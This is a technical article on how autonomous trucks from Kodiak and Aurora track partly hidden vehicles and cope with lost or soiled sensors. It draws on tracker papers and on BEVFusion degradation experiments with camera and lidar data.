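Stationary objects are much easier to track. If the truck in the highway scene saw the broken-down car clearly earlier, and the tracker can assume that the car is staying put, a speed error of 0.5 m/s adds only 2.5 m of uncertainty about its position over 5 seconds. The truck travels 145 m in that time, so keeping the car's estimated position could determine whether the truck stops in time or hits it.

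### When to drop a track

A tracker also has to decide whether an object that has disappeared is still there. Textbook trackers can store the probability p that each object exists and lower it whenever an expected detection doesn't arrive. If D is the probability that the detector would have found the object if it were there, then after a miss:

p_new = p·(1 − D) / (1 − p·D)

If a car has a 99% probability of existing and the detector normally finds it 90% of the time, one miss lowers the probability to 91%, a second in a row to 50% and a third to 9%. At 20 updates a second, the tracker would drop the car after 0.15 seconds.

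If the car has gone behind a lorry, however, the detector will probably miss it. With the detection probability D set to 2%, the probability that the car exists is still 98% after 40 misses, or 2 seconds. The tracker therefore has to work out which places are out of view and lower D for objects there. *OptiPMB* (2025) adapts the detection probability this way to keep tracking hidden objects, and *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) uses the expected detection probability. For example, if a lorry hides half of the places where a car might be, and the detector finds 90% of cars in the other half, the expected detection probability is 45%.

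Many published trackers use a simpler rule and drop a track after a fixed number of missed frames. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) calls this the most common method. It also describes SimpleTrack, which keeps a track alive as long as a low-confidence detection matches it. This helps when a car is partly hidden, because a detector may still pick up the visible part with low confidence, but not when the car is fully hidden.

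*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, never drops a track. Two of the researchers worked at TuSimple, a self-driving truck developer, but the team tested the method on recordings from cars. The tracker uses a Kalman filter to predict each object's position in every frame, then matches predictions to new detections by how much their 3D boxes overlap. If a track has no match, the tracker uses the prediction in place of the missing measurement. The filter stores positions relative to the ground instead of the moving lidar, so a parked car's predicted position stays fixed as the test vehicle drives.

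The researchers first examined why the CenterPoint tracker switched vehicles' identities in the Waymo Open Dataset. Of its 2,891 identity switches, 2,890 happened because it had dropped a track too early and started a new one when the vehicle reappeared. Immortal Tracker made 114 switches on the same data, 96% fewer. To isolate the effect of keeping tracks, the researchers also built a version of CenterPoint's tracker that used Immortal Tracker's filter and matching method but dropped tracks after two missed frames (0.2 seconds).

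| Waymo validation data, vehicles | Drops tracks after two missed frames | Never drops tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mismatches | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Missed objects | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| False detections | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 56.1% | 56.4% |

Keeping tracks almost eliminated the mismatches but barely changed the number of missed objects, because Immortal Tracker only outputs tracks that match a detection in the current frame. It keeps a hidden car's track internally so that it can match it to the car later, but leaves the car out of the object list until it is detected again. This avoids false detections in the benchmark, but a truck that relied on the list would plan its route as if the hidden car weren't there.

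The improvement was also smaller on nuScenes, where identity switches on the validation data fell from 519 to 385, while another tracker, OGR3MOT, made only 262. On TruckDrive's highway recordings, Immortal Tracker did no better than CenterPoint. Waymo's recordings last only 20 seconds each, so the tests don't show what happens when a truck keeps every track for hours.

A truck that acts on hidden tracks may brake for objects that have gone. The car behind the lorry may have taken an exit, and sudden braking for an empty lane could cause a following driver to hit the trailer. Once the lorry moves and the sensors have a clear view of the predicted position, D returns to 90%. If the car isn't there, its probability of existence then falls and the track disappears within a few frames. Until then, slowing slightly or leaving more space, as Kodiak's Tracker can request, does much less harm than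 emergency braking if the car has gone.

### Inferring the hidden shape

Amodal perception instead infers an object's full shape from the part in view. The University of Freiburg's *Unlocking human-like perception in self-driving vehicles* (2022) describes an early example by Rohit Mohan and Abhinav Valada. Ordinary segmentation software labels only the pixels where an object is visible. Mohan and Valada defined a task in which the software must also outline the hidden parts of cars, trucks and pedestrians, and released datasets and two learning methods for it.

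Such a network can base its estimate on clues that a standard length doesn't take into account, such as the design of a cab, which may suggest whether it is pulling a long trailer. But if the network outputs a single complete shape, it has the same weakness as Kodiak's rejected shortcut, because its output doesn't distinguish the guess about the hidden part from what was measured. It is also likely to do worst on vehicles that hardly appear in its training data, such as turbine-blade transporters. The two approaches can work together if the network also outputs its uncertainty, since a tracker can then use the inferred length as one more imprecise measurement.

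Kodiak's newer software may learn something similar. Kodiak's article *How We Build AI That Succeeds In Navigating The Complexity* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes GigaFusionNet, a large neural network that processes camera, lidar and radar data together and whose outputs include 3D boxes. Kodiak trains it partly on labels that another model generates using later frames. If a truck is one-quarter visible now and fully visible 3 seconds later, the labeling model can take its true length from the later frames and apply it to the earlier one. Shrivastava also lists object permanence, the idea that objects still exist when out of view, among the concepts the network learns. The article gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention the Tracker, so it is unclear how much of the earlier design remains.

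### Sensor pods and lost sensors

Kodiak mounts its main sensors in two pods that replace the truck's side mirrors. On the fourth-generation truck that Jackson describes, each pod has three cameras, two radars and a lidar, and a unit on the roof adds another camera and lidar. Kodiak planned to remove the roof unit from the next generation. Kodiak AI's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes two pods per vehicle with overlapping fields of view.

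The wide spacing between the pods helps with partial occlusion. If the pods are 3 m apart, each is 1.5 m from the truck's centreline. In the highway scene, the right pod has a clear view of the rightmost 0.6 m of the stopped car, from roof to wheels, and the left pod has the same view of the leftmost 0.6 m. A tracker that keeps precise positions for visible surfaces can work out the car's width from these two edges.

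Air and water lines run into the pods to clean the cameras and lidars. Technicians can replace a whole pod in 9 minutes because Kodiak calibrates the sensors in advance. But each pod connects to the truck through a single connector, so one bad connection could disable every sensor in the pod, and a heavy splash of mud could cover several at once. In either case, the second pod still covers the view ahead, but not the view along the affected pod's side of the truck.

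Kodiak promises in its article that if a sensor malfunctions, the truck "won't go blind" and will take the safest action using the remaining ones. The mathematics supports part of this claim. A Kalman filter needs no special rule for a lost sensor, because it receives fewer measurements and its uncertainty grows. But the system still has to recognise that the sensor has failed. If mud covers a camera and the tracker still assumes that the camera's detector finds 90% of cars, it treats each miss as evidence that no car is there, and three misses in a row can be enough for it to drop a car it was tracking. Detections from other sensors would counteract this, but those sensors may have a shorter range.

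To catch failures, the truck checks more than 1,000 components and processes ten times a second, from tyre pressure to whether camera data is valid. If a critical one is outside its limits, the truck pulls over. A separate computer, the Actuation Control Engine, can steer and brake if the main system fails. Jackson reports a filmed test in which an engineer cut a cable inside the truck, and it pulled over until both tractor and trailer were clear of traffic. The test shows the truck can respond to an abrupt failure, but a cut cable is much easier to diagnose than a lens that slowly gets dirty. Jackson doesn't say whether the cable belonged to a sensor.

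Losing the right pod would be a particular problem in the US, where trucks normally pull over to the right. The lidar in that pod covers the blind spot beside the truck, which the truck needs to check for other vehicles before it moves onto the shoulder.

### The Texas plan and launch

Kodiak Robotics' *First Responder Interaction Plan*, written for emergency services in Texas, sets out where and in what conditions its driverless trucks can operate. This operational design domain (ODD) includes controlled-access highways, ramps, frontage roads and specific surface streets, by day or night, with speed limits up to 75 mph. The trucks can operate in "moderate rain, light fog, moderate winds", but the plan gives no measurable limits for these. If a truck leaves these conditions, it should automatically pull over and wait for instructions from Kodiak's command centre. The plan doesn't mention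 blocked or lost sensors.

A truck driving at the speed limit has a reasonable stopping margin in dry weather. With the delay and braking assumed in the highway scene, it needs about 220 m to stop from 75 mph. Kodiak's chief technology officer told Jackson that the company wants reliable sensing at 300 m. If rain doubles the stopping distance, the truck needs 440 m. To stop within 300 m in that rain, it would have to slow to about 61 mph, even if the rain didn't shorten the sensors' range. The plan says trucks will generally drive below the limit "for various reasons", but doesn't give a speed for rain.

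Kodiak planned to start driverless highway deliveries by the end of 2026. In September, its trucks were travelling between Dallas and Houston on Interstate 45 with a safety observer who didn't need to take control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Guthrie reported on 7 December that the company was still preparing for the launch, in *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (2026).

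By then, Kodiak's Autonomy Readiness Measure was close to 100%. This measure is the share of claims and evidence in the company's safety case that Kodiak considers materially complete, not a detection rate or the probability that a journey will be safe. It rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and to 99% at the end of October, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

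Kodiak's driverless experience comes from hauling for the energy company Atlas in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. CFi.CN reports that 37 customer trucks there had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of September. The trucks ran with nobody in the cab, and their sensors were exposed to plenty of dust. But they drove slowly, and a slow truck needs far less distance to stop, so this work provides little evidence about detecting a half-hidden car from 170 m away.

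Kodiak's technical articles and the technology description in its annual report contain no measurements of the Tracker's accuracy. They don't give figures for how often it finds partly hidden vehicles, how far off its size estimates are, how long it keeps hidden tracks, or how much performance falls when a sensor fails. The company does appear to measure something closely related, as its annual report describes a risk assessment that breaks driving down into quantities such as "static vehicle-in-lane exposures per mile", meaning how often a truck encounters a stationary vehicle in its lane. The report gives neither that number nor the share of those vehicles that the trucks recognise in time to stop.

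## Aurora's perception system: training and testing for lost sensors

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began commercial driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025 with a self-driving system called the Aurora Driver. Its tracker works on raw sensor data, whereas Kodiak's receives only finished detections. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), a January engineering post, describes this design and how the company trains and tests it for lost sensors.

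### Lidar, radar and cameras with overlapping views

The Aurora Driver's long-range lidar, FirstLight, emits a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of separate pulses, and measures speed along with distance. The truck also has cameras, radar that measures height, and a conventional pulsed lidar for short and medium range, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025).

FirstLight has a range of more than 450 m, so a truck travelling at 65 mph can detect a stationary object more than 15 seconds before reaching it. Aurora states in its safety report that this is nearly nine seconds more than with conventional lidar. The truck covers about 260 m in nine seconds, so Aurora appears to be comparing FirstLight with a lidar that has a range of about 190 m. That is only slightly more than the 170 m that the truck in the highway scene needs to stop.

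A lidar's maximum range is a poor guide to how well it detects a half-hidden car. If its beams are 0.05 degrees apart both vertically and horizontally, about 120 of them land on the back of a fully visible car at 170 m, and nearly 60 if only the top 0.7 m is showing. At 450 m, about 17 land on the fully visible car and about 8 on the half-hidden one.

The sensors' fields of view overlap, so losing one doesn't leave a completely blind area. In a dust storm, for example, the software relies more on radar. But radar can't read signs or detect painted lane markings, so the truck may still detect the vehicle ahead while losing information it needs to steer through roadworks.

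### Mainline Perception and S2A

Aurora divides its perception software into layers that run in parallel, so one layer can detect what another misses. The main layer, Mainline Perception, combines data from all three types of sensor to detect and track familiar kinds of road user, such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

A neural network called S2A (sensor-to-adjustment) then refines each track. In every cycle, it uses a small crop of raw lidar, radar and camera data from around the object to correct the object's estimated position, velocity and orientation. Aurora says S2A makes these corrections thousands of times a second across all tracked objects.

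S2A can correct the track of a half-hidden car using only a few lidar points from its roof, even if there are too few for a detector to report the car.

However, S2A adjusts existing tracks, so another part of the software has to find the object first. The crop also has to contain the object. A car that brakes hard behind a lorry for two seconds can end up 12 m behind its predicted position, possibly outside the crop. Mainline Perception would then have to detect it again as a new object. Aurora doesn't give the size of the crops or explain how they change when a track becomes uncertain.

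### The Remainder Explainer

Under the slogan "No Measurement Left Behind", Aurora (2021) described an early version of its method for handling sensor returns that match no familiar object. The software first accounts for returns from recognised objects, fixed surroundings, sensor errors and harmless things such as exhaust fumes. It then groups the remaining returns into generic objects and tracks any that move. In a video of a box falling from a pickup truck, the software never identified the box but tracked it as a generic object and stopped the vehicle.

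The current version, the Remainder Explainer, also gives each unknown object an avoidance score based on its size, likely material and motion. The truck can drive over a tumbleweed if it has no room to change lanes, but it has to avoid a cinder block. Aurora trains this layer for high recall, which usually means more false detections. The score helps prevent these from causing needless emergency braking.

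Aurora's main example is a burnt-out trailer that partly blocked a lane outside El Paso. The training data contained nothing like it, but the Remainder Explainer gave it a high score and the truck drove around it. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often the system fails.

The Remainder Explainer also depends on receiving sensor returns. If mud covers a lidar, an object behind the mud produces no returns, and the remaining data may look consistent with an empty lane. So the truck needs separate checks on the sensors.

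### A pedestrian who appears late

Suppose a van has broken down on the shoulder and its driver is standing in front of it, hidden from an approaching truck. When the truck is 100 m away and travelling at 65 mph, the van driver steps into its lane. Aurora calls people and vehicles that appear like this "late reveal" actors. Until the van driver steps out, no layer has any data about him, and S2A has no track to refine.

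At first, only a person's shoulder and leg may be visible beside the van. If Mainline Perception can't recognise a person from those, the Remainder Explainer should still register a solid object there. Aurora doesn't describe this case, but it follows from the two layers' different roles.

The software then has to work out that the driver is walking into the lane. FirstLight's direct speed measurement helps little, because it captures only motion towards or away from the lidar, and the driver is walking across its view. S2A has to estimate his sideways speed from changes in position. If each position is uncertain by 0.1 m, two measurements 0.1 seconds apart give a speed uncertain by 1.4 m/s, which is about walking pace. With half a second between them, the uncertainty falls to 0.3 m/s, but the truck has travelled another 14 m.

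Even a quick response may not be enough. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², the truck reaches the driver's position at about 46 mph. Braking delays its arrival by only 0.4 seconds, and he walks about 0.6 m in that time. The truck would probably also have to steer away, if the next lane is free.

The truck has a much better chance of reacting in time to the van itself. If the software detects the van from 450 m, the truck has 12 seconds to slow down or change lanes before the driver appears. Aurora's trucks encounter disabled vehicles on the shoulder every day, according to the safety report, so this precaution could become routine. The precaution requires the planning software to treat a stopped van as a place where someone might be hidden.

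### A lost sensor in a construction zone

In the January post, Aurora uses a construction zone to explain why a truck can't always stop when something fails. In its example, the truck is driving in a single lane that runs for 2 miles between concrete barriers, with no shoulder. Near the start of the lane, the truck's front centre lidar stops sending data.

The Fault Management System monitors the sensors, computers, software and vehicle for such failures. *Capability spotlight* (Muzaffar, 2023) divides the system's work into detection, diagnosis, response, remote recovery and resumption of the journey. In this case, the system would detect the missing data, assess how much the loss affects safe driving, and choose a response that is possible on that road. Meanwhile, a specialist in Aurora's Command Center would receive a description of the fault and live sensor data. The specialist can send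 the truck guidance but can't drive it remotely.

Stopping at once would endanger everyone behind the truck. A loaded lorry following at 55 mph needs about 125 m to stop, and on a bend the barriers could hide the stationary truck until the lorry was closer than that. The truck would also block the only open lane, perhaps until a repair team arrived, and emergency vehicles might not get past.

The alternative is to drive on slowly with the remaining sensors. If they can reliably recognise a stopped car from 60 m, the truck can travel at up to 36 mph and still stop in time on a dry road. It would leave the construction zone in under 4 minutes, then pull over at the first suitable place. Driving on also carries some risk, especially if a worker steps out from behind a barrier, so the choice depends on what the remaining sensors can detect. Muzaffar notes that some faults may require an immediate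 stop. Losing every forward sensor would probably be one of them.

Aurora says it trains the perception software to keep working after losing one or more sensors, but the post doesn't explain how. Software that has always had lidar data may depend on it too heavily, so training would need to include examples without it.

If the main computer fails completely, an independent backup computer can take control and drive the truck to a place where it can pull off the road. Continental, a parts supplier developing hardware with Aurora, describes the backup as a specialised secondary computer. Aurora doesn't specify which sensors supply the backup or whether it runs the same perception software as the main one. If it does, a programming error could disable both.

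The safety report adds that Aurora prefers its trucks to stop on frontage roads just off the highway, at places it has selected in advance, instead of on a busy shoulder. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its journey. This policy makes sense for a minor fault, but the truck drives further with reduced sensing, so it needs a good estimate of how much it can still detect.

### Cleaning the sensors

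Dirt and water usually reduce a sensor's view without cutting off its data. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) describes how moisture blurs camera images and makes bright lights look larger. Dust or dirt on a lens can block part of the view, and ice can block all of it.

Each sensor has nozzles that blast high-pressure air and washer fluid across its surface. Aurora said in 2023 that this cleaned a lens in milliseconds, and in its 2025 safety report that it took "a fraction of a second". The truck would not travel far in either time, since it covers only about 3 m in 0.1 seconds at 65 mph. Aurora's before-and-after pictures show a clear improvement in light rain. Dried mud and ice are harder to remove, and cleaning can't remove rain between the sensor and the road. If the nozzles share a supply of fluid or compressed air, one leak could also stop all of them from working.

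The software continuously assesses the range and quality of the data from each sensor. In good conditions, the truck continues at normal speed. If the data is too poor for normal driving even after the sensors are cleaned, the truck slows down, and in severe cases it looks for a safe place to stop. A video accompanying Aurora's *Delivering a commercial service year-round* shows a truck in heavy rain driving more slowly and leaving more room around other vehicles.

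Aurora doesn't publish the thresholds at which its trucks slow or stop, but the stopping-distance formula gives an idea of what they would need to be. The table assumes a 1-second delay, braking at 3 m/s², and a stopping distance twice as long on a wet road. Aurora's trucks normally cruise at 65 mph and can go up to 75 mph when merging or overtaking.

| Range at which the truck reliably recognises a stopped car | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
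|---|---|---|
| 450 m | Over 75 mph | Over 75 mph |
| 300 m | Over 75 mph | 61 mph |
| 200 m | 71 mph | 48 mph |
| 100 m | 48 mph | 33 mph |
| 50 m | 33 mph | 21 mph |

On a dry road, the truck can lose more than half of its 450 m range before it has to slow down from 65 mph. In rain, it can lose much less. Aurora says sudden dust storms can reduce visibility to almost nothing within seconds, but braking from 65 to 33 mph at 3 m/s² takes about 5 seconds. If the range falls to 50 m faster than that, the truck will be going too fast for a while, unless radar can make up for the lost range.

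The approach relies on measuring range correctly. A lidar receives few distant returns when the road is empty or when its cover is dirty. Aurora doesn't describe how its software tells the two cases apart.

### Tests of perception and of the whole system

In the January post, Aurora lists four sources of test cases: recordings from the road, staged scenes on closed tracks, simulated sensor data and fault injection. The fault-injection tests simulate the loss of one sensor, several sensors or an entire computer.

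Most perception tests start with recordings, according to the safety report. Specialists label what was really there, such as a piece of debris, and whether it was moving. Engineers then check whether each new version of the software detects it. They can easily add sensor loss to such a test by deleting the front lidar's data from a recording, running the software again, and measuring how much later it recognises the same object.

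Recordings contain few examples of the rarest situations. Aurora had never encountered a person lying in a traffic lane on a public road, so it staged such scenes on a track, with people lying at different angles to the lane. It simulates scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, including crashes reconstructed from a database kept by NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Aurora tests perception both alone and together with motion planning, because testing it alone can miss important effects on driving. In Aurora's example, a small change in a distant object's estimated position could make the truck pass it on the other side. In the construction zone, a perception test could show whether the remaining sensors detect a worker 60 m away, while a test of the whole system would show whether the truck had slowed enough to stop for that worker.

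Aurora also runs counterfactual tests to find out what would happen if several unlikely events coincided. These could combine the two cases above, with a pedestrian appearing just after a sensor has failed. The number of combinations grows quickly. A truck with 20 sensors can lose one in 20 ways, two in 190 ways and three in 1,140 ways, and each loss matters more in some traffic situations than others. Aurora has to choose which combinations to test, and it doesn't explain how it does so.

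### The 2022 demonstration

Aurora started testing fault management on Texas highways in June 2022. *Aurora successfully demonstrates AV fault management system* (James, 2022) reported that engineers introduced artificial faults that the software interpreted as sensor damage. The truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed down and pulled over without human help.

Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes one test in more detail. One of two operators in the cab cut off the data from the front centre lidar. The Fault Management System identified the missing sensor and classified its loss as a potentially critical safety risk. The truck then slowed, searched for a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. An operator drove it back onto the highway because the software couldn't yet rejoin traffic by itself. Aurora added that ability in December 2022.

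The demonstration is good evidence that the full sequence worked on a real truck at highway speed, but it was an easier case than the construction zone because the truck could reach a suitable shoulder. Missing data, as with Kodiak's cut cable, is also easier to recognise than a lens that slowly gets dirty. Aurora counts an obstructed camera as a fault, but the test it describes in detail doesn't include one.

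Aurora said its trucks were completing "dozens" of fault-injection tests every day. Even 24 a day would be 6,000 over 250 working days, enough to calculate a useful success rate for common faults. Aurora didn't publish a success rate or say how many tests ended with an operator taking over.

### Safety case and road record

Neither the January post nor the safety report's chapters on testing and fault management give detection rates, numbers of test runs or pass marks for sensor loss. Aurora probably has much of this information, because the report lists faults, responses and reaction times among the data the company may use to measure safety.

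The closest thing to a test result in the report is a set of simulations in which Aurora recreated crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 fatal crashes, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora says it would have prevented all of them. This supports the claim that the system avoids some serious human errors. But Aurora doesn't say that it disabled any sensors in these simulations, so they aren't evidence of how the system drives after a sensor fails.

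The company also relies on a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about safety with evidence. When the software passes a test, Aurora adds the result to the evidence for the relevant claim. If the software fails, the company's Safety Review Board can require a solution, reduce the risk in another way or accept the risk. A completed safety case therefore means that Aurora's senior managers consider the remaining risk acceptable, not that the software passed every test. In 2024, the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited how Aurora manages safety, but not how well its trucks detect objects.

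Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025 (Aurora, *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025) and 250,000 in January 2026 (Aurora, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). When it launched its second-generation trucks, Aurora (2026) announced that the total had reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver.

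Most of this experience comes from highways, unlike Kodiak's driverless work in the Permian Basin. The 11 billion miles in the estimate cited by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association is still 25,000 times as far. The experience also includes few tests of sensor loss. If a truck lost a forward sensor once every 100,000 miles, there would have been only four or five such losses, and perhaps none in a construction zone.

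The word "attributed" leaves out collisions that Aurora considers someone else's fault. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides an outside check by requiring developers to report certain crashes, but they wouldn't have to report a sensor failure if the truck stopped safely on the shoulder without crashing.

An observer was also on board for many of the miles. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked for observers to return to the cab a couple of weeks after the May 2025 launch, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*.

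### Second-generation hardware

Aurora launched its second-generation trucks in July 2026, using a new vehicle, the International LT. The trucks have no observers, although a roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back on longer routes, an Aurora spokeswoman said in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*. The first ones started on the Dallas–Houston route, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026).

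Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the new FirstLight lidar has a range of 1,000 m, about twice that of the old one. Dnistran gives the range as half a mile, or about 800 m, in *Aurora's New Autonomous Truck Hardware Is Designed To Last One Million Miles*. With a range of 1,000 m, the truck could detect the broken-down van 34 seconds before reaching it, which leaves plenty of time to change lanes even in heavy traffic. The extra range doesn't help the truck detect the driver hidden in front of the van any earlier.

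Other changes make sensor loss less likely. Dnistran describes an updated cleaning system that uses jets of water and air, and sensors built to withstand vibration, abrasive dust, rain and extreme temperatures. The new computer is fully redundant, and its case is 40% smaller than the old one's. If both halves share that case, one leak or impact could damage them together, so the benefit of redundancy depends on how well Aurora has separated their power, cooling and wiring.

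New sensors also make earlier test results less reliable, because an unfamiliar sensor position can lower a detector's score considerably, as it did in the spray recordings by Piroli and colleagues. Aurora completed a new safety case for the truck and its hardware before the launch, but the announcement includes no results for driving with a sensor missing.

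## The BEVFusion experiment: soiled camera images and thinned lidar data

Kodiak and Aurora publish no detection scores for trucks with blocked sensors, so most of the available measurements come from academic tests on car data. In one of the clearest, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (November 2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues added artificial dirt to a detector's camera images or removed some of its lidar points, and measured how far its scores fell. Like many researchers, they call both kinds of damage "occlusion".

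The detector was BEVFusion, which scored 22.7% on objects 150 to 250 m away in TruckDrive's highway recordings. It does much better on nuScenes, the city driving data its designers trained it for.

### From images and points to one grid

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) converts camera images and lidar points into the same bird's-eye-view grid, so that each cell holds everything the sensors record about one patch of road.

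The camera branch first shrinks the images from six cameras to 704 × 256 pixels. A neural network divides each image into 88 × 32 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. A patch's place in the image gives its direction but not its distance. The network therefore assigns a probability to each of 118 possible distances, from 1 to 60 m in half-metre steps, and places a copy of the features at each distance, weighted by its probability. If it gives 70% to 20 m and 30% to 25 m, the copy at 20 m is multiplied by 0.7 and the copy at 25 m by 0.3. The six cameras produce about 2 million weighted copies, and the software adds up those that fall in the same grid cell, whatever their height.

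The lidar branch uses measured distances rather than estimates. It sorts the lidar points into boxes 7.5 cm wide, extracts features from them with another network, and flattens the result onto the grid.

BEVFusion then stacks the two sets of features in each cell and passes them through shared layers. These layers also use neighbouring cells, so they can correct small errors in the camera branch's distances. The last stage produces a map for each of ten object classes, with peaks at the likely centres of objects, and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity.

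The camera branch has no cells beyond 60 m, which a truck covers in about 2 seconds at 65 mph. The lidar data in nuScenes is also limited in range. It comes from a single 32-beam sensor, and *MoRAL* (2026), a paper on another system that uses this data, notes that the lidar points become sparse beyond 30 m. So the experiment can show how a fused detector reacts to damaged data, but not whether it would find a stopped car at 170 m.

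### Artificial dirt and missing points

Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion on the 6,019 validation samples in nuScenes, using the model exactly as its designers had trained it on undamaged data.

For the cameras, the researchers took the shapes of real dirt patches from WoodScape, a dataset of images from soiled car cameras, and blurred only the parts of each image inside those shapes. For the lidar, they removed between 30% and 90% of the points uniformly at random.

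| Sensors in use | Damage | mAP before | mAP after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Soiled images | 35.6% | 20.9% | 41% |
| Lidar | 90% of points removed | 64.7% | 34.1% | 47% |
| Cameras and lidar | Soiled images | 68.5% | 65.7% | 4% |
| Cameras and lidar | 90% of points removed | 68.5% | 50.1% | 27% |

The paper's headline percentages are the relative drops in the last column. The camera-only model's score fell 14.7 percentage points from 35.6%, a relative drop of 41%. Relative drops make the lidar-only and camera-only models look about equally fragile, although the lidar-only model lost twice as many percentage points and still scored almost as well as the camera-only model did with clean images.

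Soiling the camera images lowered the fused model's score by only 4%, but that was most of what the cameras had added. With clean data, adding cameras to lidar raises the score by 3.8 percentage points, from 64.7% to 68.5%. Soiling removed 2.8 of those points.

The researchers also varied the share of lidar points they removed, keeping the camera images clean:

| Lidar points removed | Lidar only | Cameras and lidar | Difference |
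|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7% | 68.5% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6% | 67.3% | 4.7 |
| 60% | 56.9% | 64.0% | 7.0 |
| 70% | 54.7% | 62.9% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 48.1% | 59.1% | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1% | 50.1% | 16.0 |

Scores fall slowly at first and then steeply as more lidar data is removed. The lidar-only model lost less than 8 percentage points when the first 60% of the data was removed, but 14 points when the share removed rose from 80% to 90%. The last column shows that clean cameras help more as the lidar data gets thinner.

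In one of the paper's examples, with 90% of the lidar points missing, the lidar-only model didn't detect an object until five frames later, when the car was closer. Labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so the delay was about 2.5 seconds, in which a truck at 65 mph would travel more than 70 m. The fused model, which also had clean camera images, found the object in the earlier frame. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how long the delay usually is.

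### Why the fused model depends on lidar

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the fused model relies more on lidar than on cameras. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because it compared mild camera damage with extreme lidar damage. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), a later description of their test data, reports how much each type of artificial dirt changes an image, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The WoodScape patterns, which the researchers compare to a subtle haze on the lens, lowered the score by 0.07 on average, while opaque dirt lowered it by 0.43 to 0.88.

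A fairer test removes each sensor type completely. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) did this in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, using a copy of BEVFusion they had trained themselves. It scored 66.9% on clean data, 56.2% without camera images and 0.0% without lidar. BEVFusion does therefore depend more on lidar than on cameras, and the dependence is far stronger than the soiling results suggest.

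The scoring partly explains this. Like MAN TruckScenes, nuScenes scores a detection by how far its centre is from the true one. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Lidar measures distance directly, while the camera branch has to estimate it. If that estimate is off by 6% for a car 40 m away, the error is 2.4 m and the detection passes only the 4 m limit.

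Unlike in object detection, the camera-only version of BEVFusion does better than the lidar-only version on tasks that depend on appearance. When Liu and colleagues had the two versions label road areas such as lanes, crossings and stop lines, the camera-only version scored 56.6% and the lidar-only version 48.6%. A truck with dirty cameras might therefore still detect most objects but lose the lane markings, and the object detection scores wouldn't show that loss.

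### Training on clean data only

The scoring can't explain a result of zero, because a camera-only BEVFusion scores about 35%. That version must have learned to detect objects from images alone, which the fused model never had to do because every training example included lidar data. When the lidar features are missing, the shared layers receive a combination of numbers unlike anything in training, and they can't use the image features even though these are intact. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of tightly coupled fusion, in which damaged features from one sensor interfere with good ones from the other.

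Kumar and colleagues chose BEVFusion partly because it processes camera and lidar data independently. It does so only in its first stages, and if the later layers need both inputs, a truck can't rely on one sensor type when the other fails.

Training on damaged data can help a great deal. *BEVFusion* by Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) describes a different detector with the same name, developed at around the same time. After further training on scans that covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, this detector scored 41.5% on such scans. A version that Zhang and colleagues tested without the extra training scored 21.1%. The two groups trained their models separately, but their scores on clean data were almost identical (67.9% and 68.1%), so the extra training is the most likely reason for the gap.

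Leaving out sensors at random during training worked less well for the MIT model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised the model's score without lidar from 0.0% to 12.1% but lowered its score on clean data from 66.9% to 56.1%. Other researchers have therefore redesigned the detector itself to handle sensor loss, as in MoME.

### Random loss and a blocked sector

Removing points at random thins the whole scan evenly, but mud on a lidar's window blocks every point in one direction. Suppose a car ahead normally returns 40 lidar points. If 60% of all points disappear at random, 16 of the car's points remain on average, and the chance of losing all 40 is about one in a billion. If mud instead blocks a 60-degree sector that contains the car, the lidar gets no points from it, even though the sector holds only a sixth of an evenly spread scan.

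The contrast grows with distance. A car at 170 m is about 0.6 degrees wide, so a blocked strip containing less than 0.2% of the scan could hide it completely.

Results from the two groups fit this reasoning. All four rows below are for the MIT model with clean camera images.

| Lidar data removed | Share of scan | mAP before | mAP after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 70% | 68.5% | 62.9% | Kumar and colleagues |
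| Everything outside a 120-degree sector | 67% | 66.9% | 20.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Random points | 90% | 68.5% | 50.1% | Kumar and colleagues |
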